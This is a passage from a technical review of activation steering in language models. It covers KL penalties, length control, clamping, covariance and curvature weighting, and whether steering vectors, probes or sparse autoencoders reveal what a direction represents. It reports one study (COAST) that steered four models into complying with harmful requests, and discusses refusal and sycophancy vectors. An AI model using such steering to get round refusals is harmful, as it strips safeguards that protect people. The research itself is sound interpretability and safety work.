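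The effect of a KL penalty also depends on the prompts used to compute it. The penalty discourages the intended change along with unintended ones if it is computed on the prompts that a researcher wants to steer. Using unrelated prompts leaves the target behaviour free to change, but protects only the abilities that those prompts exercise.

Penalties usually reduce side effects without eliminating them. *RL Post-Training in Diffusion Transformers Is Activation Steering* (2026) describes two versions of an image-generation model trained to score well with an automated judge of human preferences. The version trained without a KL penalty kept 38% of the original model's "colour energy", and the version trained with one kept 55%, so the penalty prevented a little over a quarter of the loss. Steering vectors fitted to imitate the two versions kept almost exactly the same amounts.

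A simpler option is to limit the vector's length, since otherwise the search can often gain a little more reward just by making the vector longer. The researcher can subtract a multiple of the squared length from the objective, or shrink the vector back to a maximum length whenever it exceeds that maximum. The limit has to apply to αv, not to v alone. Length measures only how far the activation moves, and two changes of the same length can have very different effects because the model is much more sensitive to some directions than to others.

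### When staying close to the original model gets in the way

Some objectives learn from pairs of answers to the same prompt, one that shows the behaviour and one that doesn't. Bi-directional preference optimisation (BiPO) compares how much steering raises the probability of each. With y⁺ for the answer that shows the behaviour and y⁻ for the ordinary answer, it calculates

Δ = log(p_v(y⁺)/p₀(y⁺)) − log(p_v(y⁻)/p₀(y⁻))

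and searches for a vector that makes Δ large when added and strongly negative when subtracted.

Wu, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Improved Representation Steering for Language Models*, suspect that this comparison with the original model limits BiPO when the target behaviour is drastic. Their example is mentioning the Golden Gate Bridge in answers to programming questions, which the original model would almost never do.

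For example, suppose the original model gives the bridge answer a log-probability of −60 and the ordinary answer −20, and steering changes these to −50 and −25. Then Δ is 10 + 5 = 15, which counts as good progress. But the ordinary answer is still e²⁵ times as likely as the bridge answer, so the steered model will keep writing ordinary answers.

Wu and colleagues' alternative, RePS, compares the two answers' average log-probability per token under the steered model, without dividing by the original model's probabilities. It gives extra weight to target answers that are unlikely under the original model. To train the vector for suppressing a concept, it removes any positive component of the activation along the vector instead of subtracting the vector, which avoids the overshoot that subtraction can cause.

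These objectives were tested on AxBench, which combines grades for concept presence, instruction following and fluency into a score from 0 to 2.

| Objective | Gemma-2-2B, layer 10 | Gemma-2-9B, layer 20 |
|---|---|---|
| BiPO | 0.199 | 0.217 |
| Predict the target answers, with no comparison | 0.663 | 0.788 |
| RePS | 0.756 | 0.892 |
| Prompting, for comparison | 0.698 | 1.075 |

RePS differs from BiPO in several ways, so the gap between them does not show how much staying close to the original model weakens steering. Still, a researcher who had tried only BiPO might have concluded that steering could not produce most of these concepts.

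### Why doubling a push can do far more than double the damage

The KL divergence between the steered and unsteered predictions is zero, its lowest possible value, when there is no push. A smooth curve is flat at its lowest point, so a tiny push adds almost nothing, and the divergence grows roughly with the square of the push. For example, if a model is evenly split between two words, raising one word's logit by 0.5 gives a divergence of 0.031, and raising it by 1 gives 0.120, nearly four times as much.

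Larger pushes can be worse still, because the network's response is nonlinear. Azizi, Baghaei Potraghloo and Pedram (2025), in *Activation Steering for Chain-of-Thought Compression*, derive an upper limit on the damage. Let v have length 1, let m be the initial rate at which the logits move per unit of push, and let b be a limit on how quickly that rate can change as the push grows.

1. If the network responded linearly, a push of α would move the logits a distance of mα. Bending adds at most ½bα².
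2. The KL divergence is at most a quarter of the squared distance that the logits move.
3. Combining these gives

KL ≤ ¼(mα + ½bα²)² = ¼m²α² + ¼mbα³ + (1/16)b²α⁴

The α² term dominates when the push is small and the α⁴ term when it is large. Doubling the push therefore multiplies the limit by something between 4 and 16. With m = b = 1:

| Push (α) | Limit on KL | Limit after doubling the push | Increase |
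|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.0028 | 0.0121 | 4.4 times |
| 1 | 0.56 | 4.0 | 7.1 times |
| 10 | 900 | 12,100 | 13.4 times |

The limit is too loose to be useful for large pushes, because the actual divergence can grow more slowly. For small pushes, a practical rule is to keep the coefficient to no more than about 2√ε/m, with a further reduction for bending, so that the divergence at each token stays below a budget ε. Quadrupling the budget only doubles the permitted push. Azizi and colleagues estimate m and b from 50 recorded activations, so the rule does not strictly guarantee that every token stays within the budget.

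With ε set to 0.001, the rule gave a strength for a vector that makes step-by-step reasoning more concise. At that strength, the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B went from using an average of 3,984 tokens on MATH-500 to 1,543, while its accuracy hardly changed (88.8% before, 89.0% after). In tests at a range of strengths, accuracy began to fall near the one the rule had given. A budget this small can allow such a large effect because it applies to each token and can add up to about 4 over an answer of 4,000 tokens.

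### Should steering preserve an activation's length?

Adding a vector usually makes an activation longer. One way to correct this is to scale the result back to the original length:

h' = (h + αv) × ‖h‖/‖h + αv‖

where ‖h‖ is the length of h. Another is to rotate the activation towards v until it reaches a chosen alignment, keeping its length fixed throughout. Rotation also makes the dose more even. Adding a vector of length 10 at right angles to an activation turns it by 45 degrees if the activation has length 10, but by only 14 degrees if it has length 40.

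Aparin and Gaintseva (2026), in *A Geometric Account of Activation Steering through Angle-Norm Decomposition*, compared six ways of steering seven models, with 1 to 70 billion parameters, for truthfulness, sentiment and low toxicity. Linear probes detected these properties about as well from an activation's direction alone as from the whole activation, but detected almost nothing from its length, which supports steering by rotation.

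However, lengthening the activations slightly can work better than keeping their length fixed. At high strengths, strict rotation, which preserves length, made the models much worse at predicting ordinary text. Making the rotated activations 1.2 times as long as the originals reduced perplexity by a factor of about 1.8 and changed scores on the steering tasks by no more than about 2.5 percentage points. Aparin and Gaintseva didn't try a larger factor, so one might work better still.

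To see what the extra length does, suppose an activation has length 10 and no component along v, and the target alignment is 0.7 (1 would mean pointing exactly along v).

| Method | Component along v | Everything else | Total length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rotate | 7.0 | 7.1 | 10 |
| Rotate, then lengthen by 1.2 | 8.4 | 8.6 | 12 |
| Add 9.8v | 9.8 | 10 | 14 |

All three results agree. The next layer normally reads a rescaled copy of the activation, so activations that differ only in length give it the same input, and it adds the same output to the residual stream. That output changes a short activation more than a long one, which may be how length affects stability. Aparin and Gaintseva offer another explanation, that a longer activation has more room for information other than the target concept. Addition tuned to give every token the same alignment also tended to be more stable than strict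 rotation at high strengths.

Scaling activations back to their original length after adding a fixed vector made little difference. Of two methods that preserved length, one produced much higher perplexity than the other at large steering strengths, so preserving length cannot be what makes steering stable.

*Selective Steering* (2026) concludes the opposite, that preserving length is essential. It compares a rotation that keeps the length fixed with an earlier method that unintentionally changes it and that almost completely failed on several models. The two findings may be compatible, because an uncontrolled change in length could disrupt a model even if a modest, uniform increase helps it. Researchers should therefore control the length, but they have no general reason to fix it at its original value.

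### Clamping and steering fewer tokens

Clamping can also act as a safeguard. The researcher sets a permitted range for the component along v, rather than a single value, and corrects only the activations that fall outside it. With a range of 0 to 40, a component of 55 becomes 40 and a component of 25 stays as it is. If v has length 1, c is the component after the push, and c* is the nearest permitted value, the correction adds (c* − c)v to the activation.

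In *A Coin Flip Per Token*, Eshraghi, Gondara and colleagues (2026) combined clamping with two other safeguards. They restored each activation's original length and applied a repetition penalty, which makes the model less likely to choose tokens it has already written. When they steered Gemma-2-2B away from toxicity, using all three safeguards reduced the perplexity of its text from about 82 to 30 and cut repetition to roughly a third.

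These figures don't show how much clamping contributed, because the repetition penalty acts on the choice of tokens and would reduce repetition even if the activations stayed the same. Eshraghi and colleagues argue that the safeguards did not weaken the steering, because they applied the same push with and without them. But a clamp makes the push smaller whenever it corrects an activation that the push has taken too far.

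The perplexity figures also need careful interpretation. Eshraghi and colleagues used GPT-2 to measure how predictable the steered model's own writing was, whereas Aparin and Gaintseva measured how well steered models predicted passages from Wikipedia. *On The Effectiveness-Fluency Trade-Off In LLM Conditioning* (2026) reports that several studies have found perplexity to be an unreliable measure of the quality of generated text. For example, a model's text can be very predictable because it repeats one simple sentence.

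The main experiment in *A Coin Flip Per Token* tested whether steering has to act on every token. At each token, the software added the steering vector with probability p and otherwise left the activation alone. With p = 0.5, Llama-3.1-8B kept over 95% of the reduction in toxicity that came from steering every token. Steering emotions required adding the vector more often. On Gemma-2-2B, lowering p from 0.9 to 0.5 kept 90% of the reduction in toxicity but only 43% of the increase in fearful text. Steering a smaller share of tokens also lowered perplexity and repetition.

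Eshraghi and colleagues held the steering strength fixed in their main comparison and changed only the share of tokens steered, so they did not test whether steering half the tokens is better than steering all of them half as hard. When KL divergence grows with the square of the steering strength, steering half the tokens at full strength should roughly halve the total divergence, while steering every token at half strength should cut it to a quarter. Occasional strong steering may still have an advantage if the model suppresses weak changes. In a separate test, the best strength tended to rise as the share of steered tokens fell.

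### Weighting changes by covariance

A limit on length treats all directions as equally costly. Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Minimizing Collateral Damage in Activation Steering*, try to account for what else a push disturbs. They define collateral damage as the average squared change along every feature other than the target. If δ (delta) is the change to the activation, the damage is

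δᵀSδ

where S is a matrix that says how costly it is to move in each direction. It is impractical to list every feature, so they estimate S from activations on general text. Movement then costs most along the directions in which the model's activations are usually large. Their method, COAST, fixes the activation's length and its alignment with the steering direction, then searches for the result with the least damage. If S treats all directions alike, the answer is an ordinary rotation.

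Nguyen and colleagues used COAST to make four models comply with harmful requests. At the same rate of compliance, COAST preserved up to 20% more accuracy on general benchmarks than plain addition did. Its advantage over ordinary rotation was much smaller and less consistent. On Llama-3.2-3B, it raised average compliance from 52.7% to 54.8% and accuracy from 60.1% to 60.4%. On Qwen2.5-14B, it lowered compliance from 7.6% to 6.9% and barely changed accuracy. Most of the improvement over addition therefore seems to come from the rotation rather than the weighting.

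They also report a correlation stronger than −0.9 between collateral damage and accuracy on each of six benchmarks. This is weaker support for their measure than it appears, because they obtained the data by varying the steering strength. Stronger steering moves the activation further and also lowers accuracy, so almost any measure of movement would correlate strongly with accuracy.

It isn't obvious that a penalty should discourage movement along the directions where activations vary most, and a two-dimensional example shows the alternative. In this example, activations are centred on zero, with a variance of 4 along the first axis, 1 along the second, and no correlation between them, so their covariance matrix is S = diag(4, 1). The push δ = (x, y) must move the activation by 1 along the steering direction d = (1, 1)/√2, so x + y = √2, or about 1.41.

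One sensible aim is to change little where activations vary most, on the theory that the model stores a lot of information there. This means minimising

δᵀSδ = 4x² + y²

which is smallest when y is four times x, giving δ = (0.28, 1.13).

Another sensible aim is to stay within the ordinary range of activations. A move of 1 is less unusual along the first axis, where the standard deviation is 2, than along the second, where it is 1. This means minimising

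δᵀS⁻¹δ = x²/4 + y²

which is smallest when x is four times y, giving δ = (1.13, 0.28).

| Aim | Push δ | Length | δᵀSδ | δᵀS⁻¹δ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Make the push as short as possible | (0.71, 0.71) | 1.00 | 2.50 | 0.63 |
| Change little where activations vary most | (0.28, 1.13) | 1.17 | 1.60 | 1.30 |
| Stay in the ordinary range | (1.13, 0.28) | 1.17 | 5.20 | 0.40 |

The two weighted pushes produce the same shift along d but point 62 degrees apart. The push that protects the high-variance axis moves the activation further from the ordinary range than the shortest push does, while the push that stays in the ordinary range more than doubles the disturbance along the directions in use. COAST is closer in purpose to the push that protects the high-variance axis, although it also keeps the activation's length fixed.

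Protecting high-variance directions can cause problems when other directions have almost no variance, because the penalty barely limits movement along those. If the variances were 4 and 0.01, minimising δᵀSδ would give a push of about (0.004, 1.41). The second component is 14 standard deviations, far outside the normal range of activations. Covariance estimates in spaces with thousands of dimensions tend to include such low-variance directions, some of them only because the sample of activations was too small.

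Ridge regularisation tempers this by replacing S with S + λI, where I is the identity matrix. The penalty becomes

δᵀSδ + λ‖δ‖²

so every direction now carries a cost of at least λ. In the original example, this changes the push as follows:

| λ | Push δ |
|---|---|
| 0 | (0.28, 1.13) |
| 1 | (0.40, 1.01) |
| 5 | (0.57, 0.85) |
| Very large | (0.71, 0.71) |

As λ grows, the covariance matters less and the solution approaches the shortest push. Choosing λ therefore means deciding how far to trust the estimated covariance, and it can change the direction of the push considerably.

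### Removing the most sensitive directions

Covariance describes how activations usually vary, which may have little to do with how the model's output changes when they are pushed. In *The Sharp Directions Are Against You*, Azizi, Fayyazi and colleagues (2026) measured the curvature of the probability of a token that signals the target behaviour. Curvature here is how quickly the effect of a push changes as the steering vector changes in each direction. They then removed the vector's components along the directions with the highest curvature, usually 15 of them.

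Removing a small component of a vector can greatly reduce the damage the vector does. Suppose a vector (x, y) does damage equal to 100x² + y². For (0.2, 0.98), the damage is 4 + 0.96 = 4.96. Setting x to zero removes only 4% of the vector's squared length but reduces the damage to 0.96.

In Azizi and colleagues' experiments, the sensitive directions accounted for 1–5% of the vectors' squared length. The cleaned vectors produced more of the intended behaviour than the originals in all 25 combinations of task, model and layer tested. On Llama-3.1-8B, cleaning also reduced the KL divergence from the unsteered model by a factor of 3 to 4.

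The biggest improvements were on refusal. Qwen2.5-7B refused 78% of harmful requests without steering. Depending on the layer, adding the original refusal vector lowered this to between 36% and 44%, and adding the cleaned vector raised it to between 88% and 98%. The original vectors were a weak baseline, since they came from only 20 pairs of examples and often pushed in the wrong direction. But reversing their sign was not enough to fix them. At one layer, Qwen refused 68% of harmful requests with the reversed vector and 98% with the cleaned one.

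The high-curvature directions overlapped with the high-variance directions barely more than two random sets would. Neither weighting in the two-dimensional example would reliably find the high-curvature directions. To avoid the directions a model is most sensitive to, a researcher has to measure sensitivity directly.

Removing too many directions takes away useful parts of the vector. For sycophancy on Llama, removing 5 worked better than removing 25. Azizi and colleagues measured curvature at a coefficient of 1 but tested the vectors at higher ones. Their theoretical guarantees do not cover these higher coefficients, because curvature grows with the square of the coefficient and the sensitive directions may change as the activation moves.

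The cleaned vectors were much less disruptive than the originals, but they still moved the model far from its normal predictions. On Llama, the KL divergence at each token fell from about 19 to roughly 5 or 6, which is still thousands of times the budget of 0.001 used to shorten reasoning.

### What regularisation adds to an inference

Suppose two vectors each make a model agree with the user on 90 of 100 questions where it had disagreed. The first leaves the model's accuracy on unrelated factual questions unchanged, while the second halves it. The second may work by preventing the model from judging what is true, so that it agrees because it has no better answer. The first vector's effect is better evidence of a specific push towards agreement, because general disruption is a less likely explanation.

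The size of the improvement depends on what the researchers checked. *Steering at the Source* (2026) found that steered text could lose coherence in ways not predicted by declines in knowledge and fluency. A standard benchmark can therefore show little change when a reader would notice a lot. Side effects can also depend on the target. In *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026), one steering method lengthened answers from about 360 tokens to 1,000 when the researchers pushed hard towards compassion, but barely changed their length when the researchers pushed towards honesty.

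A small side effect does not show what the direction represents, because gradient descent with a KL penalty optimises only for producing the behaviour with small side effects. Hewitt's vector for four unrelated tasks was found this way. The penalty also affects which vector is found. In the two-dimensional example, the choice of penalty alone determined which of two directions, 62 degrees apart, the researcher would have reported.

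Adjusting a vector after computing it can also make the evidence harder to interpret. Curvature-based removal uses the probability of a target token to decide which parts of the vector to keep. It selects against sensitivity and does not search directly for the behaviour, but unlike a plain difference of means, the cleaned vector depends on the model's output. Azizi and colleagues handled this properly by testing on prompts they had not used to make or clean the vectors.

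A penalty can also hide a real effect. In *The Halt Vector* (2026), the researchers trained a model to reproduce the effect of a steering vector that shortens reasoning, and tried penalising any drift of the activations away from the intended direction. With a penalty weight of 16, the activations moved only 0.5% as far along the intended direction as they did without the penalty. The penalty had suppressed the edit along with the drift, so the output was indistinguishable from the output with no edit.

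The researchers had set a limit in advance on how much drift a run could show and still be tested for behaviour, and no penalty weight kept drift within it. They therefore called the result uninformative rather than concluding that the penalised method cannot work. The same check is useful when a regularised vector seems to do nothing. If the activation has barely moved along the intended direction, the experiment has tested the penalty rather than the direction, and the researcher should try again with a weaker penalty.

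## Does a successful test show what the direction represents?

Regularisation can help researchers find a vector that makes a model refuse reliably and leaves its other abilities intact, but that vector may have little to do with how the model represents refusal. Statisticians would call this an identification problem. A quantity is identified when only one value is consistent with the data, but many different vectors can produce the same steered output.

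In an invented example, a model's activations consist of three numbers. The first records how harmful the request is, the second records how apologetic the reply should be, and the later layers don't use the third. Adding (x, y, z) to the activations raises the refusal score by 2x + y and the number of apologies by y.

| Push | Change in refusal score | Change in apologies |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 0, 0) | +2 | 0 |
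| (0, 2, 0) | +2 | +2 |
| (1, 0, 5) | +2 | 0 |

A researcher who measures only refusal cannot tell these pushes apart, although the second does not change the record of harm. Counting apologies as well identifies the second push, but no measurement of the output can distinguish (1, 0, 0) from (1, 0, 5). Joshi and colleagues warned of this kind of ambiguity when they said that other vectors may work as well as the one a researcher found. Hewitt's four-task vector shows the converse problem, in which a single direction has several unrelated effects.

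### Directions that the later layers ignore

Venkatesh and Kurapath (2026), in *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models*, turn the case of the ignored number into a general argument. Let o(h) be the logits that the model computes from an activation h. For a small push, the change in the logits is roughly proportional to the push:

o(h + αv) ≈ o(h) + αJv

Here J, the Jacobian, is a table of how fast each logit changes as each number in the activation changes. Now take a direction v₀ that the later layers ignore, so that Jv₀ = 0. Then

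J(v + v₀) = Jv + Jv₀ = Jv

and v + v₀ has the same effect as v. The same is true of v + 2v₀, v − 7v₀ and every other multiple, so infinitely many vectors produce the same output.

The algebra is correct but applies only to small pushes, because normalisation lets a long v₀ change the output. J also differs between prompts, so a small push along v₀ must leave the output unchanged on every prompt, not just the one used to calculate J.

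Such directions may not exist. A typical model has about 50,000 logits and 4,000 numbers in each activation, so J has more than enough rows for a change in any direction to affect the logits. Venkatesh and Kurapath point to earlier evidence that a network's output is sensitive to relatively few directions. The later layers therefore probably respond very little to many directions, but a large enough push along one of them still has an effect.

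The argument still allows much of v to be identified. If v and v′ have the same effect on every logit, then J(v′ − v) = 0, so they differ only in dimensions that don't affect the later layers. If those layers respond to 1,000 of 4,000 dimensions, matching all the logits fixes 1,000 numbers and leaves 3,000 free. The fixed part might well be the model's representation of the concept. Researchers usually leave much more of v free, though, because they tend to measure only one behaviour. A single score fixes only one number, which in the invented model was not enough to distinguish harm from apology.

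Venkatesh and Kurapath also argue from symmetry. One can rewrite a network's weights so that every activation h becomes Ah, where A is an invertible matrix. Steering with Av then gives the same output that steering with v gave before. But this is the same intervention described in new coordinates, and they acknowledge that nobody can exploit this symmetry in a model whose weights stay fixed.

### Two vectors can match because neither does much

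Venkatesh and Kurapath tested the idea by steering Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct at a middle layer for formality, politeness and humour. They computed a difference-of-means vector v for each trait from 50 pairs of prompts, then added a random vector w perpendicular to it. They generated ten answers to each of 100 new prompts using v, did the same using v + w, and scored the text mainly by counting marker words.

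They compared the scores using Cohen's d, the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation, and treated anything below 0.2 as negligible. Over ten random choices of w, d averaged 0.08 in Qwen and 0.10 in Llama. From this and the derivation, they concluded that steering vectors are "fundamentally non-identifiable".

The experiment gives much weaker support than those figures suggest. Venkatesh and Kurapath chose the size of w so that v + w was about as long as v. Since w is perpendicular to v, w must then be short, by Pythagoras' theorem. If v + w is at most 5% longer than v, w is less than a third as long as v, and the cosine between v and v + w is at least 0.95. Almost any system would respond similarly to two pushes that are nearly the same, even a model that ignores no part of either.

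They also steered with w alone, which scored between 96% and 101% of the score for v. They count this as further evidence of equivalence, but according to the derivation, adding w alone should do nothing if the later layers ignore it. If w does nothing and v scores about the same, then v has no detectable effect on the score either.

Invented scores out of 100 for formality show how different the two situations are:

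| Situation | Unsteered | v | w | v + w |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| v works and the later layers ignore w | 20 | 80 | 20 | 80 |
| Neither vector does much | 78 | 80 | 79 | 80 |

In both rows v and v + w are equivalent. In the second row w also reaches 99% of the score for v, because the text was already formal. Only the unsteered score shows the difference, so the first thing to check in a claim that two vectors are equivalent is how much each one changes the score compared with no steering. Random vectors could also make text as formal as v does, but Raj found that random vectors of matched length had almost no effect on the behaviours in that study.

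In the same experiments, Venkatesh and Kurapath expected the scores for v and v + w to correlate strongly from prompt to prompt, but the correlations ranged from 0.02 to 0.41 across ten choices of w. When they repeated the comparison in four kinds of prompt, including emails and ethical dilemmas, all 24 values of d fell between 0.21 and 0.63, above their threshold of 0.2. If v itself moves the score by only 0.4 standard deviations, a d of 0.3 means that adding w has changed most of the effect.

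Venkatesh and Kurapath ran a test on the logits, using a w as long as v. They measured the distance between the logits for v and for v + w, and divided it by the distance between the logits for v and for an unrelated random vector r of the same length. The ratios ranged from 0.49 to 0.90, and they took values below 1 as a sign of equivalence. But the ratio can be below 1 even if the later layers ignore nothing. Suppose v, w and r each move the logits by a distance of 1 in unrelated directions. Then the logits for v and v + w are 1 apart and those for v and r are √2 apart, which gives a ratio of 0.71, close to the 0.70 average of the six reported ratios.

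So the derivation establishes that some freedom exists wherever the later layers ignore something, while the experiments say little about how much.

### Hundreds of perpendicular vectors with one effect

An experiment on Qwen1.5-1.8B-Chat provides better evidence that very different vectors can have the same effect. A researcher started with a vector of length 7 that made the model answer requests with computer code. The researcher then used gradient descent to find a second vector, perpendicular to the first, that had the same effect on the activations eight layers later, then a third perpendicular to both, and so on. Roughly the first 800 vectors made the model write code on prompts that were not used in the search. The original vector clearly changed the model's behaviour, since the model refused the test request without it.

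Perpendicular vectors can share a component along one direction, so finding 800 of them doesn't show that the model has 800 representations of code. For any direction d of length 1, the squared cosines between d and a set of mutually perpendicular vectors add up to at most 1. With 800 vectors, the average squared cosine is at most 1/800, which corresponds to a cosine of about 0.035. That is small, but the new vectors were long, and a vector of length 20 with a cosine of 0.035 has a component of 0.7 along d. The original vector would have the same component if its cosine with d were 0.1.

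All 800 vectors could thus work through a single cause, if a component of 0.7 is enough to trigger it. This would also explain why some of them stopped working when the researcher shortened them to length 7. But the search may have found unusual responses to changes larger than those that normally occur in the model, or the model may have several ways of producing code. Under any of these explanations, the original vector's success is little evidence of what it represents. If only 1% of its squared length lies along d, comparing the whole vector with other vectors would mostly compare the other 99%.

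### A "truth" subspace that held the model's answer

People can agree on which part of the activation matters and still be wrong about what it represents. For example, *Causal Sufficiency Without Semantic Alignment*, from the 2026 ICML machine-learning conference, studied how three chat models check arithmetic. It looked for a subspace, meaning several directions taken together, that encodes whether a sum is correct.

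Distributed Alignment Search (DAS) looks for the part of an activation that plays the role of a chosen variable. It assumes that each such variable occupies its own linear subspace (Bau Lab, *Distributed Alignment Search*).

1. Run the model on two inputs, such as the false sum 17 + 25 = 43 and the true sum 8 + 6 = 14, and record both activations.
2. Replace the false sum's component in a candidate subspace with the true sum's component, and leave the rest alone.
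3. Check whether the model now accepts 43, as it should if the subspace carries the variable "this sum is correct".
4. Adjust the subspace by gradient descent and repeat over many pairs, keeping the model's weights fixed.

If P is the matrix that picks out the component within the subspace, step 2 is

h′ = h₁ + P(h₂ − h₁)

This method steers the model with a new vector taken from another run each time. In all three models, the search found a subspace that could move wrong predictions towards right ones. The subspace is therefore causally sufficient in the sense used for steering vectors, and the obvious name for it was "arithmetic truth".

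The researchers then trained two probes and tested them on held-out samples. The probe for whether the sum was actually correct did no better than chance. The probe for whether the model would label the sum correct was right every time, so the subspace held the model's prediction.

Whether a probe can show what a direction represents depends on the samples. If the model is always right, "the sum is correct" and "the model will call it correct" are true of the same samples, so a probe can't tell them apart. Only samples the model gets wrong can separate the two. The two results imply that such mistakes were common in the held-out samples, because if the model had been right on 80% of them, a truth probe could have scored 80% by reading off the model's prediction.

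Changing a model's activity in a subspace can correct its errors even if the subspace doesn't represent whether a sum is true. If the model wrongly rejects a true sum, anything that pushes its verdict towards "correct" fixes the mistake, though the same push could make it accept a false sum. The information about which way to push comes from outside the subspace.

When the researchers prompted the models to reason step by step before answering, the models got the sums right by routes that bypassed the subspace, which is why the paper describes the subspace's contents as a prediction bias. This makes it harder to defend the original name by saying that a model can only represent what it takes to be true, and that its prediction is what it takes to be true.

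Models can settle on an answer before they begin a long piece of reasoning. Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso (2026) trained probes on the last token before a model began its reasoning, and on most tasks these probes predicted the final answer with an AUC above 0.9 (0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect). Steering along the probe directions also affected the answers. A direction can therefore both predict an answer and affect it when used for steering because it represents the model's decision, whatever considerations produced it.

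### When a correctness vector favours the wrong answer

Yu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *The Answer-Basin Representation Hypothesis*, extend this suspicion to directions for correctness, safety and social bias. They propose that such directions mainly track how likely the model already is to give each answer. They define an answer's likelihood as the total probability of all the texts that would express it, because a model can word the same answer in many ways.

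To separate likelihood from correctness, researchers trained probes on pairs of answers to the same question, always labelling the correct answer as positive. In the first condition, the model gave the correct answer a much higher probability than the wrong one. In the second, it gave the wrong answer a higher probability. The researchers then used each probe to pick answers to the same new questions, and compared the results with a baseline that picked the answer with the highest average log-probability per token. In all 12 combinations of four models and three benchmarks, the probe from the first condition beat the baseline and the probe from the second did worse than it, although both were trained on accurate labels.

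Yu and colleagues trained another set of probes only on pairs of wrong answers, to predict which one the model rated more likely. On ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, these probes still picked the correct answer most of the time.

| Model | Correct by average log-probability | Correct by a probe trained on wrong answers only |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 50.0% | 78.0% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 56.4% | 81.0% |
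| Gemma-3-4B | 55.6% | 69.7% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 65.4% | 83.3% |

Someone who saw only the last column could easily take these for probes of correctness.

Yu and colleagues also computed a difference-of-means vector from correct and wrong answers and added it to Gemma-3-4B on two benchmarks. The vector gave a larger boost to whichever answer the model already favoured, even when that answer was wrong.

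Steering that exaggerates a model's existing preferences can look like an improvement in truthfulness. Suppose a model answers 100 two-choice questions, giving the correct answer a probability of 80% on 90 of them and 20% on the other 10. If steering squares the odds, these probabilities become 94% and 6%. The average probability of the correct answer rises from 74% to 85%, but the more probable answer to each question stays the same.

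The steering result comes from a single model and measures which answer gained more, not how often the choice changed. It also allows a more favourable interpretation than the one for arithmetic. An answer that a model rates as likely may also be one that it represents as correct, and a direction for "what the model represents as correct" would behave as Yu and colleagues observed. Their results do rule out a fixed push by these vectors towards answers that are in fact correct.

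### Can a dictionary of features settle the meaning?

A sparse autoencoder appears to offer a direct way to check what a vector represents. If the vector represents a concept, its decomposition into dictionary features should include the feature for that concept.

Shukla tried this for 950 concepts in *Behavior Is Not Representation*, also at ICML 2026. The concepts came from AxBench and CryptoBench, a set of security concepts. Shukla made vectors with four steering methods at five layers of a chat version of Gemma-2-2B, decomposed them, and checked whether the matching feature was among the top 20. It was for at most 0.4% of the concepts, or about four, and none of the 20 combinations of method and layer did significantly better than chance. Twenty features drawn at random from a dictionary of 16,000 would include the matching one about 0.1% of the time.

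Vectors calculated directly from activations somewhat resembled features in the dictionary, but mostly those for formatting and syntax. Vectors trained by gradient descent had the largest effects on behaviour but were almost perpendicular to the features for their concepts.

The vectors may contain the concepts even if the autoencoder doesn't find them, because it may be unable to decompose a steering vector. Mayne, Yang and Mahdi (2024) gave two reasons to doubt that it can in *Can sparse autoencoders be used to decompose and interpret steering vectors?* They studied a corrigibility vector they had made with contrastive activation addition from 340 pairs of prompts, at layer 14 of Gemma 2 2B.

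An autoencoder learns from whole activations, and a steering vector is a difference between activations, which is usually much shorter. To measure how active each feature is, the autoencoder multiplies the activation by a matrix, adds a fixed offset for each feature, and sets anything below a threshold to zero:

f = σ(Wh + b)

If h is short, the offsets b dominate the decomposition. Mayne and colleagues showed this by decomposing a vector of zeros, which represents nothing. Its strongest features were nearly the same as those of the corrigibility vector.

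| Feature number | Corrigibility vector | Zero vector |
|---|---|---|
| 4888 | 95.04 | 89.06 |
| 15603 | 36.34 | 35.94 |
| 7589 | 18.89 | 19.80 |
| 2350 | 11.35 | 10.74 |

Lengthening the steering vector does not solve this. On average, activations in this model are strongly negative along feature 4888 whatever the text, and the autoencoder has learned an offset of about 86 to cancel that. Suppose a corrigible answer has a component of −83 along the feature and its opposite has −86. Adding the offset brings both close to zero. But subtracting the second activation from the first leaves 3, and adding the offset to that gives 89. The feature then appears strongly active even though it barely distinguishes the two answers.

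The other problem is that features cannot have negative activations. Among the features active on either kind of prompt, 51.2% were more active on the prompts without the behaviour. These features should have negative coefficients in a steering vector, but the autoencoder sets them to zero. It can also add misleading features in their place. Features 14004 and 3517 point in nearly opposite directions, with a cosine of −0.82. A vector that contains −5 units of feature 14004 has a component of −5 × −0.82 = 4.1 along feature 3517, so the decomposition includes feature 3517 even though it is rarely active on either kind of prompt.

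These problems could account for many of Shukla's failures, and perhaps for some of the formatting features that appeared. They explain the results for gradient-trained vectors less well, because the angle between a vector and a feature's direction involves no offset, and a negative component would produce an angle well above 90 degrees.

However, a right angle is weaker evidence than it seems, because later layers ignore some directions. If a vector has a component of 1 along the correct feature and 5 along ignored directions, its cosine with the feature is only 0.2. A vector may also work by making later layers compute the concept, without resembling the model's own representation of that concept at the layer where the vector is applied.

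The dictionary may also be at fault. On AxBench, SAE features steered much better when researchers labelled them using annotated datasets rather than descriptions written by a language model, which suggests that many features were mislabelled. *Geometry, Not Scale Alone, Predicts Sparse Recovery of Causal Subspaces* reports that the model, the place in the network and the dictionary together determine how well a few SAE features can rebuild a subspace found by DAS. Two measures of the dictionary's geometry, taken before any rebuilding, predicted 89% of the variation in how well the features rebuilt the subspace. Such measures could help researchers distinguish between a concept that is missing from the vector and one that the dictionary cannot express.

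Mayne and colleagues suggest decomposing the two activations first and subtracting afterwards. The autoencoder then receives the kind of input it was trained on, and the subtraction can give negative values. But this introduces two sets of reconstruction errors instead of one. In *SAE features for refusal and sycophancy steering vectors*, subtracting the average features of harmless prompts from those of harmful ones identified the same two features for refusal as two algorithms that fit the vector directly. So decomposition can give consistent results, at least for a behaviour as distinct as refusal. Shukla's result would be much more convincing if it held up under this procedure.

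Another option is to run the autoencoder on the model's later activations, with and without steering, and see which features change. Research described by MATS, a training programme for AI safety researchers, measures a vector's effects this way and then designs vectors to change a chosen feature with few other changes. This method avoids most of the problems with differences, although a strong push can still take activations outside the range the autoencoder was trained on. It also shows what the vector causes rather than what it represents.

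### Evidence that would support a claim about meaning

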